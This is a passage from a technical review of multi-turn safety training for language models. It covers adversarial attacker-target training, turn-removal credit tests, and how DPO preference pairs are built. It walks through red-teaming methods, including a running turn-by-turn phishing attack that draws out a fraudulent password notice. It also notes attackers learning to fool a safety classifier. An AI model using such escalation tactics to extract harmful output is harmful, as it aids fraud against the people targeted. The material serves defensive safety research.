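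Reducing the noise would take many more tokens. If the 982 tokens cover one continuation from each reply, sampling ten from each would bring the total to about 11,000, six times the baseline.

### Why pairs go stale

*Q* depends on how the current model continues the conversation, so every round of training makes the old values less accurate. Suppose that, before training, the target writes the fraudulent notice in 80% of continuations after the list of features and in 10% after the advice on checking a notice, which makes the advice better by 0.7. After one round, the target has learned to refuse at turn 4, and the figures fall to 10% and 5%. The list is now nearly harmless, and training on a new pair would aim for a margin of only 0.05. Further training on the old pair would still aim for 0.7, making the model withhold the list from the course instructor for little gain in safety.

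New conversations also supply prefixes that the model now reaches. Gao and colleagues call the mismatch between old prefixes and new ones covariate shift, and their experiments with ordinary chat show how much it matters. Besides the DPO versions, they trained the same model with the regression loss in four ways. The table gives the win rates over the original model in per cent, again averaged over five turns:

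| Training data | Prefixes from an existing dataset | Prefixes from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, scored by the end of the conversation | 54.2 | 56.3 |

The bottom right cell is REFUEL after one round. New prefixes and scores from the end of the conversation each added two to three points, and their effects were roughly additive. The variants rank in the same order as in the DPO comparison, with slightly larger differences, but no single step's gain is far beyond chance. The benefit came late in the conversation. At turn 5, REFUEL won 59.4% of comparisons against 48.4% for the simplest version, but at turn 1 it did worse, winning 54.6% against 60.0%.

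In a second test, the user's questions came from existing conversations and did not respond to the model's answers. Old prefixes did far more damage here on one dataset. The version that trained on any turn but kept the old prefixes won 34.4% of comparisons with the original model, so training had made it worse, while REFUEL won 79.6%. On another dataset, the version with old prefixes won 78.6% and REFUEL won 82.8%.

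A second round of REFUEL raised the average in simulated chat only from 56.3% to 56.6%. MTSA gained more from its second and third rounds, which lowered the ASR on Zephyr by a further 12 and 7 points, possibly because REFUEL's simulated user stayed the same while MTSA's attacker changed and exposed new weaknesses. But Guo and colleagues did not train a model for three rounds on the first round's conversations, so some of MTSA's later gains may come from longer training alone.

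### SEAS: a new attacker every round

The effect of changing the attacker is easiest to see in a single-turn method. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker and a target over three rounds, both with DPO. The target started as a Llama-3-8B model without special safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the target answered each one five times. When the five answers included a safe and an unsafe one, they could form a preference pair. Both replies therefore came from the current target, and no one had to write a refusal.

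Diao and colleagues then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table shows the ASR in per cent:

| Attacker | Target before training | after round 1 | after round 2 | after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| after round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| after round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| after round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

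The final target looks almost safe against the original attacker, but it fails more often against the attacker from its own round than the untrained target did against the untrained attacker. That attacker has learned to find the remaining weaknesses, although it never trained against the final target.

An old attacker also soon stops producing pairs because its success rate falls. If the attacker succeeds half the time on a given prompt, five independent answers will almost always include both a safe and an unsafe one. At an average success rate of 3.1%, at most about 15% of prompts would give such a mix. The rest would mostly give five safe answers, which can't form a pair.

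The 74.0% should be treated with some caution because Diao and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to label the attacker's training data and apparently also to score these tests. The attacker may partly have learned to provoke answers that the classifier misclassifies as unsafe. It could also choose its own requests within broad categories of risk, whereas MTSA's attacker had to pursue a given goal. That may be why MTSA's final attacker succeeded only 23.5% of the time against the final target. A stricter test of MTSA would train a new attacker against the finished target and measure its success rate.

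### MAGIC: training without stored pairs

MTSA and SEAS renew their data three times. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) renews it at every training step and uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of preference pairs. The attacker rewrites a request, the target gives a group of replies, and a safety classifier scores each one. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The attacker and target take turns training, each frozen while the other trains.

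Wen and colleagues class MTSA among earlier methods whose attackers are partly fixed or work from stored data. MTSA and MAGIC differ in this respect only by degree, since MTSA updates its attacker between rounds and MAGIC freezes its own while the target trains. In MAGIC, however, the target's replies are always current.

To test the value of a changing attacker, Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a frozen one. Training against the frozen attacker gave a lower ASR on disguised harmful requests, 12.7% against 19.8% for the full method. But that model answered only 81.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 23.5%, compared with 33.2%. In this experiment, the changing attacker mainly protected helpfulness. Half of MAGIC's training requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites those as well, so the target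 also practises on harmless requests that look like attacks. MTSA's target doesn't get this practice because its harmless prompts come from ordinary conversations.

Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn method, but its training game consists of one rewritten request and one reply. MAGIC's benefit carried over poorly to longer attacks. On disguised single requests from another test set, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Under X-Teaming, where an attack counts as successful if any of ten multi-turn strategies works, it fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. The success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

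## Pairs at the turns that made the harm possible: He et al.'s TRACE

Choosing pairs from early turns requires a way to tell which of those turns mattered. MUSE-D uses how often attacks succeeded after a given attacker move, and MTSA tries a second reply and continues the conversation from there. He et al. start from a successful attack and remove one earlier exchange. If the target then no longer gives the harmful answer, they treat that exchange as partly responsible. They devised this test to train an attacker, then reused its results to choose DPO pairs for the target.

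### Removing one exchange

Suppose an attack succeeds at turn *T*. The test replaces the attacker's message and the target's reply at an earlier turn *t* with the placeholder "A round of dialogue is omitted here." The rest of the conversation stays the same, and the target answers the attacker's last message again. A classifier published with HarmBench scores the old and new answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score above 0.9 counts as harmful. Turn *t* is attack-critical if the new answer is no longer harmful, and redundant if it still is.

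In successful attacks, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical and 52.9% were redundant. When He and colleagues ran the test on failed attacks, 94.1% of removals left the final answer safe. The other 5.9% made it harmful, which means the removed exchange had been preventing the attack from succeeding.

In the password conversation, suppose the attack ends at turn 4, when the model writes the fraudulent notice. Removing the overview of company announcements at turn 1 would probably change nothing. Turn 3 is critical because the model might refuse if it were removed. Without its list of features that make employees trust a notice, the request for a notice "with those qualities" refers to nothing, leaving only a request for a message that collects passwords.

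The result changes if the attack runs one turn longer. Suppose the judge scores the notice 0.85, just below the threshold, and the attacker asks the model to adapt it for one department at turn 5. Removing turn 3 leaves the finished notice in the history, so the model can adapt it without the list. The test would mark turn 3 as redundant, even though the notice was based on it.

This happens because the test keeps the later replies, which the target wrote with turn 3 in its context. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) avoid this problem with a related test. They replace a user message with a neutral one and replay the conversation, so the target writes new replies from that point on. But the attacker's later messages stay fixed and may no longer fit those replies.

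### Turns that can replace each other

Suppose the summary of fraud warnings at turn 2 also describes what a convincing notice looks like. Either turn 2 or turn 3 would then give the attacker enough for turn 4. Each would look redundant when removed alone, because the other remains, but removing both would stop the attack. Some of the 52.9% may therefore be turns that mattered.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, handles this case better. It averages a turn's effect over every order in which the turns could be added to the conversation, so it would give each of these two turns half the credit. He et al. describe their test as an approximation and say it doesn't aim to recover Shapley values. With four earlier turns, the full calculation needs 15 new answers instead of four. That is practical for short attacks, but a conversation with several missing turns is also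 less like what the target would normally see.

### One new answer

The test labels a turn using a single new answer and a fixed cut-off, so a drop in score from 0.91 to 0.89 makes the turn critical, while a larger drop from 0.99 to 0.91 makes it redundant. Subramanian and colleagues are stricter, requiring a drop of at least 0.40 for their strongest label and discarding a trial if rerunning the unedited conversation doesn't reproduce the original exactly.

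He and colleagues ran the target at temperature 0, which removes sampling randomness from its replies but doesn't make them stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested repeated answers to the same prompts, reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped 7.8% of the time on average at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends at least ten samples per prompt. Suppose the target would still comply in 70% of samples without a certain turn. Judging by one sample would wrongly label that turn critical 30% of the time. Requiring most of ten samples to be safe would reduce this to about 5%.

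Any disturbance to the conversation can also break an attack. Subramanian and colleagues deleted a random 15% of the user's words from harmful conversations and had the target regenerate its later replies. Of the final answers that had been harmful, 49.5% became safe according to one judge and 43.1% according to another. These rates are close to the 47.1% from the removal test, although the deletions ignored which turns mattered. The two experiments used different models, and deleting scattered words differs from removing one exchange, so one rate can't simply be subtracted from the other. But some turns may count as critical only because removing them disturbed the text.

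As a control, researchers could insert an irrelevant exchange into each attack, check that the attack still works, and then replace that exchange with the placeholder. If the harmful answer often disappeared, the placeholder itself would be affecting the result. He et al. report no such control. Their evidence for the test is that using its results in training raised the attacker's average success rate from 72.4% to 77.5%.

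Human judgements give some independent support for removal tests in general. Subramanian and colleagues had two people mark the essential user turns in attacks, and both rated 117 of the conversations at least partly unsafe. In 70.9% of these, a simple removal test, which rescored the conversation with a classifier instead of generating new replies, found at least one of each annotator's essential turns, compared with 34.8% for random selection. A model trained on labels from their stricter replacement test reached 99.1%. Removal therefore finds useful information, but a single removal gives a noisy label.

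Even a perfect removal test couldn't show whether the target's reply was at fault, because it removes the attacker's message too. If the attacker claims at turn 3 to work in the IT department and the target merely acknowledges this, the exchange may be critical because of the claim, but DPO can change only the acknowledgement. A direct check would replace the target's reply in the history with the proposed safer one and regenerate the final answer. This requires generating one more answer per pair, and He et al. don't report doing it.

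### Two kinds of pair

After finding the critical turns, He and colleagues use the safety classifier Qwen3Guard to check the reply at each one. Let *C* be the set of critical turns in a conversation. $G_t$ is 1 if the classifier finds the reply at turn *t* harmful and 0 otherwise, and $R_t$ is 1 if the reply is a refusal. The latent-risk turns *L* and the harmful turns *H* are then

$$L=\{t\in C: G_t=0,\ R_t=0\},\qquad H=\{t\in C: G_t=1\}\cup\{T\}.$$

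*H* always includes the final turn *T*. TRACE excludes harmless refusals at critical turns because a refusal would be a poor choice for the rejected reply.

In both kinds of pair, the target's original reply is the rejected one and a new reply to the same prefix is the preferred one. The instructions for the new reply depend on the turn. At a latent-risk turn, it should answer the question but leave out details that would make later misuse easier, limit the information to legitimate uses and, where relevant, mention a likely misuse. It may refuse only if the question itself calls for a refusal. At a harmful turn, it should refuse, briefly explain the risk and, where possible, offer a safe alternative.

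For the version of the password attack that ends at turn 4, the pairs might look like this:

| | Latent-risk pair at turn 3 | Harmful-turn pair at turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's message | asks what makes employees trust a genuine notice | asks for a notice with those qualities that requests a password |
| Rejected reply | the list of convincing features | the fraudulent notice |
| Preferred reply | explains that staff trust familiar senders and channels, warns that fraudsters imitate them, and recommends checking with the IT department | refuses, gives the reason, and offers a notice that sends staff to the usual login page |

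SafeMTData would leave turn 3 unchanged. MUSE-D could also build a pair at that turn, but its instructions for the preferred reply do not distinguish latent risk from direct harm.

### When the course instructor asks

As with MUSE-D's intermediate pairs, the model in training can't tell the attacker from a course instructor who asks the same first three questions and receives the same first two answers, so it will give both of them whatever answer it learns for turn 3.

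The latent-risk pair does reduce this burden on the instructor. Instead of refusing, the preferred reply in the table answers most of her question and adds a warning she could use in the course. But the attacker also gets most of an answer. If the reply explains that staff trust familiar senders and channels, the attacker can still ask at turn 4 for a notice with those qualities.

Narrowing the answer helps most when the attacker needs a detail that the instructor can do without. For example, the instructor may need only the principle that urgency makes people careless, but the attacker wants the exact wording that gets the most responses. When both need the same information, the protection has to come at turn 4. By then the instructor asks for a staff quiz and the attacker asks for a message that collects passwords, which gives the model a way to tell them apart.

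Whether a narrower answer is worth giving also depends on who usually asks. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask the turn 3 question is an attacker, and the narrower answer reduces an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 5%. Among 20,000 people, 20 would be attackers, and the narrower answer would prevent one harmful notice. The other 19,980 would each get a somewhat less complete answer. That could be reasonable for a short warning, but much less so if the answer left out something most of them needed.

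### About 7,000 pairs

To collect the data, He and colleagues ran their trained attacker on 5,000 harmful requests from the training set of WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. The attacker succeeded on 4,464. The removal test identified 2,528 critical turns in these conversations, and the final dataset contains 2,248 latent-risk pairs and 4,777 harmful-turn pairs.

The last figure is slightly too high under the paper's own definitions. Each successful conversation contributes its final turn, which gives 4,464 harmful turns. The latent-risk turns account for 2,248 of the 2,528 critical turns, leaving at most 280 others. The total can be no more than 4,744, which is 33 fewer than reported. An error this small would hardly affect training, but anyone reproducing the dataset should not expect the counts to match.

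The counts also suggest that most of the attacks were short. If 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical here too, the 2,528 critical turns came from about 5,400 earlier turns, or 1.2 per conversation. Counting the final turn, the average attack would have taken about 2.2 turns. The average could be higher if the researchers skipped the test for two-turn attacks, as they did when training the attacker. Either way, the password attack would be longer than most conversations in the dataset, and final turns make up more than nine-tenths of the harmful-turn pairs.

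### Three datasets on the same model

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on SafeMTData, MUSE's published dataset, and their own pairs. For SafeMTData, they used supervised fine-tuning and mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, as Ren and colleagues had done. They used DPO for the other two datasets. They also ran a version of their own training without the latent-risk pairs.

The first four columns of results show ASR in per cent, and the last two show the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

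| Training data | ActorAttack | MUSE attack | He and colleagues' attacker | Mean ASR | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.17 | 51.57 | 87.84 | 62.19 | 86.5 | 34.2 |
| SafeMTData | 3.14 | 9.43 | 28.30 | 13.62 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| MUSE-D | 30.81 | 6.28 | 50.94 | 29.34 | 82.5 | 32.8 |
| He and colleagues, without latent-risk pairs | 17.61 | 1.26 | 10.06 | 9.64 | 83.5 | 32.0 |
| He and colleagues, with latent-risk pairs | 15.72 | 1.89 | 9.43 | 9.01 | 84.5 | 35.6 |

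This table gives the untrained model's mean as 62.19%, the average of its three scores, but the paper prints 58.63%. The paper also reports two success rates for ActorAttack against that model, 47.17% in this table and 34.59% in its main comparison of attacks, a difference of 20 successful attacks on the 159 HarmBench prompts. The settings may have differed, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

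He and colleagues' pairs do better on mean ASR partly because one of the three attacks averaged is their own. Without that attack, SafeMTData has the lowest mean, at 6.3%, compared with 8.8% for He and colleagues' full dataset and about 18.5% for MUSE-D. He and colleagues' pairs and SafeMTData each do best against the attack that produced their conversations, which for SafeMTData was ActorAttack. MUSE-D also has its lowest ASR against MUSE's attack, although He and colleagues' pairs do even better there. Rahman and colleagues had found much the same pattern for XGuard-Train and SafeMTData.

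A fairer way to compare two datasets is to use an attack that produced neither of them. MUSE's attack succeeds 9.43% of the time against a model trained on SafeMTData and 1.89% against one trained on He and colleagues' full dataset. ActorAttack succeeds 30.81% of the time against a model trained on MUSE-D and 15.72% against one trained on He and colleagues' dataset. The attacks succeed less often against He and colleagues' dataset in both comparisons, so its advantage extends beyond its own attacker. These comparisons test each training recipe as a whole, because the datasets also differ in size, in the models that wrote them and, for SafeMTData, in the training loss.

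How long an attack searches can matter as much as how similar it is to the training data. This may help explain why MUSE-D's scores against ActorAttack and MUSE's attack reverse the order that Yan and colleagues found. He and colleagues allowed MUSE's search only two iterations, and it succeeded against the untrained model 51.57% of the time, compared with 78.5% in Yan and colleagues' tests. The 1.89% therefore shows resistance to a fairly small search, and a longer one might find more weaknesses.

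The comparison also seems to use an old version of He and colleagues' attacker, because its 87.84% success rate against the untrained model matches the score of the attacker they had trained against that model. They report no new attacker trained against the defended models. SEAS showed that this can be misleading, since its final target looked almost safe until it was tested against an attacker from its own round.

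The DPO datasets also differed in their effect on single-message attacks. On disguised harmful requests from the WildGuardTest test set, He and colleagues' full dataset lowered the ASR from 36.39% to 7.72%, and MUSE-D lowered it to 13.35%, but SafeMTData raised it to 41.84%. On undisguised requests, SafeMTData raised the ASR from 3.88% to 8.98%, while He and colleagues' pairs reduced it to zero. SafeMTData may have taught the model to refuse late in a conversation, while the large share of ordinary helpful data may have weakened its refusals elsewhere.

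### What the latent-risk pairs added

Adding the latent-risk pairs lowered the mean ASR from 9.64% to 9.01%, or from 46 successes to 43 out of 477 across all three attacks. ActorAttack had three fewer successes and He and colleagues' attacker had one fewer, but MUSE's attack had one more. Another training run could easily reverse such a small difference.

He and colleagues attribute the improvement to earlier intervention in the conversation. The experiment can't show this, partly because the full version used 2,248 more training pairs than the reduced one (almost 50% more). As with MUSE-D, a fair test would train both versions on the same number of pairs. ASR also measures only whether an attack succeeds. Measuring how many turns the attacker needed, or how much useful material it had obtained before the first refusal, would test early intervention more directly.

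By contrast, the harmful-turn pairs alone reduced the mean ASR by more than 52 points. This simpler dataset provided almost all the protection against these three attacks. Most of its pairs come from final turns, which a judge can find without a removal test.

The latent-risk pairs may have done more for general ability. They make up about a third of the full dataset, and their preferred replies answer the user, which could keep the model from learning that refusal is always best. The model trained with them scored 3.6 points higher on GPQA and one point higher on GSM8K. But if the test used GPQA's main set of 448 questions, the GPQA gain is only 16 questions, which could well be chance. On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, both versions scored 73.5%.

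### Over-refusal without a direct test

He and colleagues conclude that their method avoids over-refusal, but they report no over-refusal score. Their capability tests are exam questions, and a model could answer them all correctly and still refuse the course instructor. They describe WildGuardTest as covering refusal behaviour, but report only attack success rates from it.

A standard over-refusal test might miss the main drawback of latent-risk pairs. These pairs teach the model to answer with less detail and more warnings, and a test that counts refusals would pass such an answer. It would be better to have people rate how useful the replies at early turns are, before and after training, without knowing which model wrote them.

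Some suitable conversations already exist. Subramanian and colleagues built 516 attacks, each paired with a harmless conversation that has the same scenario and a similar opening but a safe aim. They also collected 587 harmless conversations designed to look suspicious. Their detector wrongly flagged 20.4% of these, compared with 5.5% of the harmless conversations in their main test set, so testing only on ordinary conversations could greatly underestimate the rate of false positives.

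## Who writes the preferred and the rejected reply

Once a method has chosen a turn, it must specify who writes each of the two replies. This matters because DPO trains the model towards everything that distinguishes the preferred reply from the rejected one, including its author's habits of wording.

### Sources of the two replies

The simplest way to get a preferred reply is to sample the target several more times on the same message and have a judge pick a safe answer. Both replies in a SEAS pair come from the current target in this way. The method fails if the target never answers safely.

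The preferred reply can be a rewrite produced with an added safety instruction, as in MUSE-D, He et al.'s TRACE and the first round of MTSA. A stronger model can also write it, as Llama3.1-405B did for RED QUEEN Guard. A person can write exactly what the developer wants, but this is slow, so developers often have to reuse one human-written refusal for many prompts.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) takes the preferred reply from an improved version of a model and the rejected one from the original. DPO alone made the model safer but its text worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the improved model's replies, followed by DPO, produced fluent, safe text.

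The target's actual failure is the natural choice for the rejected reply, since training then works against something the target does say. Reusing another model's failure, as Yan and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-7B, takes less work but may miss the target's weak points. A developer can also write a harmful reply by hand when the rollouts contain no failure, though the target might not fail in those words.

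Generating new replies from the target model takes more resources than reusing stored ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that methods that generate pairs during training need frequent access to a judge. Generating a batch before training and mixing it with existing data takes fewer resources. The paper also counts replies from a recent checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the model, as on-policy.

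### Six models and seven sources

The most direct test of these choices dates from 2025. Researchers gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same supervised training, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs. The prompts always came from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, while the sources of the replies varied. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to the first 100 requests in AdvBench. In the table, "best" and "worst" refer to the scores of a reward model, and the figures are ASR in per cent, so one point is one request:

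| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's preferred | target's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o's | target's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| a larger model's | target's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| best from six small models | worst from the same six | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
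| best from eleven models | worst from the same eleven | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| SafeRLHF's preferred | SafeRLHF's rejected | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| target's best | target's worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

Pairs from the target alone gave the lowest ASR on every model. The three worst sources all paired the target's own rejected reply with a preferred reply it hadn't written. The researchers found the same pattern with prompts from HH-RLHF. Each model's average on five standard tests of general ability varied by at most two points between sources, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

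Two rows use SafeRLHF's preferred replies. The mean ASR was 25.7% when the rejected replies also came from SafeRLHF, and 56.5% when they came from the target itself. Using the target's own replies as the rejected half therefore made the result much worse, although these are the replies that training is supposed to correct. The preferred replies were the same in both rows, so who wrote them can't be the whole problem.

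### Style or wrong labels?

The researchers attribute this to the model learning surface differences between the preferred and rejected replies. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred reply and the target wrote every rejected one, the model can lower the loss by moving towards GPT-4o's wording, without becoming any more likely to refuse. Small changes in each token's probability are enough to lower the loss substantially. Suppose each reply has 100 tokens, and training makes every token of the preferred reply about 7% more likely and every token of the rejected reply about 6% less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is then 1.3 and the loss 0.24, the same values as in the first worked example.

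The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but on the target model's own pairs, the scores of preferred and rejected replies overlapped. DPO also reached a very low training loss on the GPT-4o pairs, yet the attack success rate stayed high. Across models and sources, the attack success rate was lowest where the classifier separated the replies moderately well. If the two replies in a pair are very similar, the model may have too little to learn from.

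But a classifier can also separate the replies because one is safe and the other harmful, as they should be in a good pair. The researchers tried to find the surface feature directly, using SafeRLHF's preferred replies with the target's own rejected ones. The ASR started at 51%. It was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. None of these features explains the result, and the researchers conclude that subtler factors are responsible.

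Mislabelled pairs might explain the table about as well. In the three worst rows, the target's reply seems to have been labelled as rejected because the target wrote it, whether or not it was worse. In the other four rows, a reward model or a person had compared the two replies. All six targets had already had safety training, so some of their replies to harmful prompts were probably refusals. If 40% were, 4,000 of the 10,000 pairs would have trained the model away from a refusal it already gave. One could separate the two explanations by keeping only pairs in which a judge finds the target's reply harmful and the other reply safe, then checking whether the gap remains.

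RED QUEEN Guard provides a partial check on the arrangement in the third row. For Llama3.1-70B, it used preferred replies from a larger model and still cut the ASR to 1.3%. Every rejected reply came from a successful attack, which made the labels more reliable. But the test reused the training scripts, so a model that had learned only the style of the preferred replies might also have passed.

The results also depend on how attack success is measured. When GPT-4o judges the replies, Llama-2-7B has an ASR of 53% after training on GPT-4o's preferred replies and 10% after training on its own. A cruder measure, which checks for standard refusal phrases, gives 64% and 66%. It may miss refusals from the model trained on its own replies if they use other wording.

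The experiment used single messages in both training and testing, so applying its results to long prefixes is an inference. The style problem could be worse in a conversation, where the prefix already contains several of the target's own replies, so another author's reply would stand out more. Wrong labels should be less common at harmful turns, because most multi-turn methods use a judge to check that the target's reply there was harmful. That check can't confirm the label at latent-risk turns.

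### Self-generated pairs can still fail

Evidence from other tasks also favours the model's own replies. *CroCo* (2026), which transfers preferences between languages, trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on pairs written by a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the starting model, and often stayed the same or fell slightly, whereas pairs from EuroLLM itself improved scores in 10 of 14 settings. The smaller model wrote both replies in each of its pairs, so a difference in style between the preferred and rejected replies can't explain the weak result. However, its size may have limited what EuroLLM could learn from it.

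Two papers report contrary results. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes pairing a small Portuguese-language model's own refusals with its own harmful answers. DPO fitted the pairs, but the model's safety did not change. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong prior tendency to comply, and advises against trusting the training margin without reading newly generated replies. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training with off-policy samples was significantly more stable than purely on-policy training.

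### Refusals that fit any request

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.9 billion parameters from the video platform Bilibili. For the preferred replies in its safety pairs, the team compared refusals from a human-written collection with refusals the model wrote itself under a system prompt telling it to refuse. The rejected reply was the model's ordinary answer. The human-written refusals raised the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the model lost abilities it already had. The model's own refusals avoided both problems, so the team used those.

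They attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a reply *y* of *n* tokens after prefix *h*, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid h)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_i\mid h,y_{<i})\right),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the *i*-th. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token a probability of one half, on average. Human-written refusals had a high perplexity under the Bilibili model, but the report gives no figures for perplexity, refusals or forgetting.

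The published example suggests another explanation, because its two replies differ in content as well as authorship. When a user asks how to create a computer virus, the human refusal apologises and invites another question, in words that would suit any request. The model's own refusal explains the harm a virus does and suggests ways to protect a computer. A person or a model could have written either reply.

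Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested that difference in content with supervised fine-tuning in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They found that a model learns a fixed refusal much as it learns any other fixed sentence, with both taking about 100 training steps. On a batch of four harmful prompts, the fixed refusal produced a gradient about eight times as large as the one from replies written for each prompt, so it pushed the model much more strongly towards new wording.

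Specific refusals also lasted longer. After further training on school mathematics, the share of AdvBench requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for a model with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for a model with specific refusals. But the fixed refusals didn't cause more over-refusal. The model with fixed refusals refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 9.6% for the model with specific refusals. This doesn't support the Bilibili team's claim about refusal rates, though Zhang and colleagues mixed in nine harmless examples for every harmful one and did not use DPO in this test.

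### Choosing among fifty replies

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues take both replies from the target model, which answers each prompt 50 times. A reward model gives each answer *y* a helpfulness score *r(y)*, and a cost model gives it a harm score *c(y)*, which is negative for safe answers. The preferred reply is the safe answer with the lowest product *r(y)c(y)*. The rejected reply is the most harmful answer or, if none is harmful, a safe answer with a poor combination of scores.

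Suppose a flat refusal has *r* = 0.5 and *c* = −4 (product −2), an explanation with a safe alternative has *r* = 3 and *c* = −3 (product −9), and a detailed answer close to the safety limit has *r* = 6 and *c* = −0.5 (product −3). The rule picks the explanation because it has the lowest product. In practice, Zhang and colleagues count answers with *c* below 0.1 as safe, so *c* can be slightly positive. The rule would then prefer an answer with *r* = −4 and *c* = 0.05 (product −0.2) to one with *r* = −1 and *c* = −2 (product +2), even though the second is safer and less unhelpful.

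They compared this method with SafeRLHF's original pairs on three models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to AdvBench, first after DPO and then after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions:

| Model | SafeRLHF pairs, after DPO | Own pairs, after DPO | SafeRLHF pairs, after further training | Own pairs, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
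| Alpaca | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

The model's own pairs did better in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth they did worse by less than one request. Further training then undid most of the protection, wherever the pairs came from. Alpaca had the largest gain after DPO, even though a model of the same kind had written the SafeRLHF replies. Much of that gain probably came from having 50 replies to choose from.

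A further test on Alpaca kept the same candidates and changed only the rule for the preferred reply. A random safe answer led to 11.9% harmful answers after DPO, compared with 13.3% for the full rule. After further training, the two were almost equal, at 61.0% and 60.8%. Choosing the safe answer with the lowest perplexity gave 58.6%, and the highest gave 65.8%. A developer could therefore skip the elaborate rule with little loss of safety, but should avoid the most unusual replies. (Alpaca's 13.3% here and 58.1% in the main comparison are supposed to reflect the same method, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

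### When the target has no safe reply left

Zhang and colleagues had to skip 34.4% of prompts for Alpaca and 11.5% each for Mistral and Vicuna because none of the 50 answers was safe. The target model most needs training on these prompts. The researchers suggest drawing more samples or adding checked replies from another source, and they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

A long attack makes this problem worse. At turn 5 of the password conversation, the target only has to adapt a notice it has already written. If it complies 98% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that five new samples contain no refusal, and a 36% chance that 50 samples contain none. At the 99.9% compliance rate in the swear-word experiment, even 50 samples would contain a refusal only about 5% of the time.

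Resampling alone would thus leave the most compromised prefixes out of the data. *MTSA* cites the target's low initial safety as its reason for starting with rewrites. Rewriting under a safety instruction elicits replies that the target can write but almost never generates otherwise. Training omits that instruction and has to make the same replies likely after the prefix alone.

Perplexity can understate that change. Suppose a refusal has 100 tokens, the first with a probability of 0.001 after the compromised prefix and the other 99 with a probability of 0.5 each. Its perplexity is 2.13, compared with 2 if the first token were as likely as the rest. The reply looks natural by this measure, although the target model would begin it only once in a thousand attempts. This is good for a preferred reply, because training has to change whether the model refuses but can leave its writing style as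 it is.

If the rewrite fails too, an outside author can write the preferred reply. The target could then paraphrase it so that both replies in the pair have the same style, though none of the studies here tests this. Another option is to move the pair to an earlier turn, where the target can still produce safe replies. SafeMTData's rule of intervening at the first harmful turn has this advantage.

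### Filters for a finished pair

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a report on two Japanese language models, gives explicit rules for building preference pairs. Each model answers every prompt four times, and a judge scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred reply and the lowest-scoring one the rejected reply. For a safety pair, the preferred reply must score above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 and beat the rejected reply by at least 1 point. For a helpfulness pair, it must score above 6 on a scale of 1 to 10 and win by at least 2 points. The team also excludes pairs in which one reply is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't just learn to prefer a certain length.

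Liu and colleagues did not test what each filter contributes, and safety prompts account for only 1,193 of the smaller model's 154,561 pairs. The rules would need changes for attack data. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 passes even if both replies are safe, so harmful turns also need an upper limit on the rejected reply's score. The length limit would discard many useful pairs, because a refusal would need at least 200 tokens if the fraudulent notice has 300.

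The evidence suggests the following checks for a multi-turn pair:

1. Both replies answer exactly the same prefix, and the judge reads that prefix and knows the attacker's goal.
2. At a harmful turn, the preferred reply is safe and the rejected one harmful, each by a fixed threshold as well as by a gap in score. At a latent-risk turn, the way the conversation continues supports the label.
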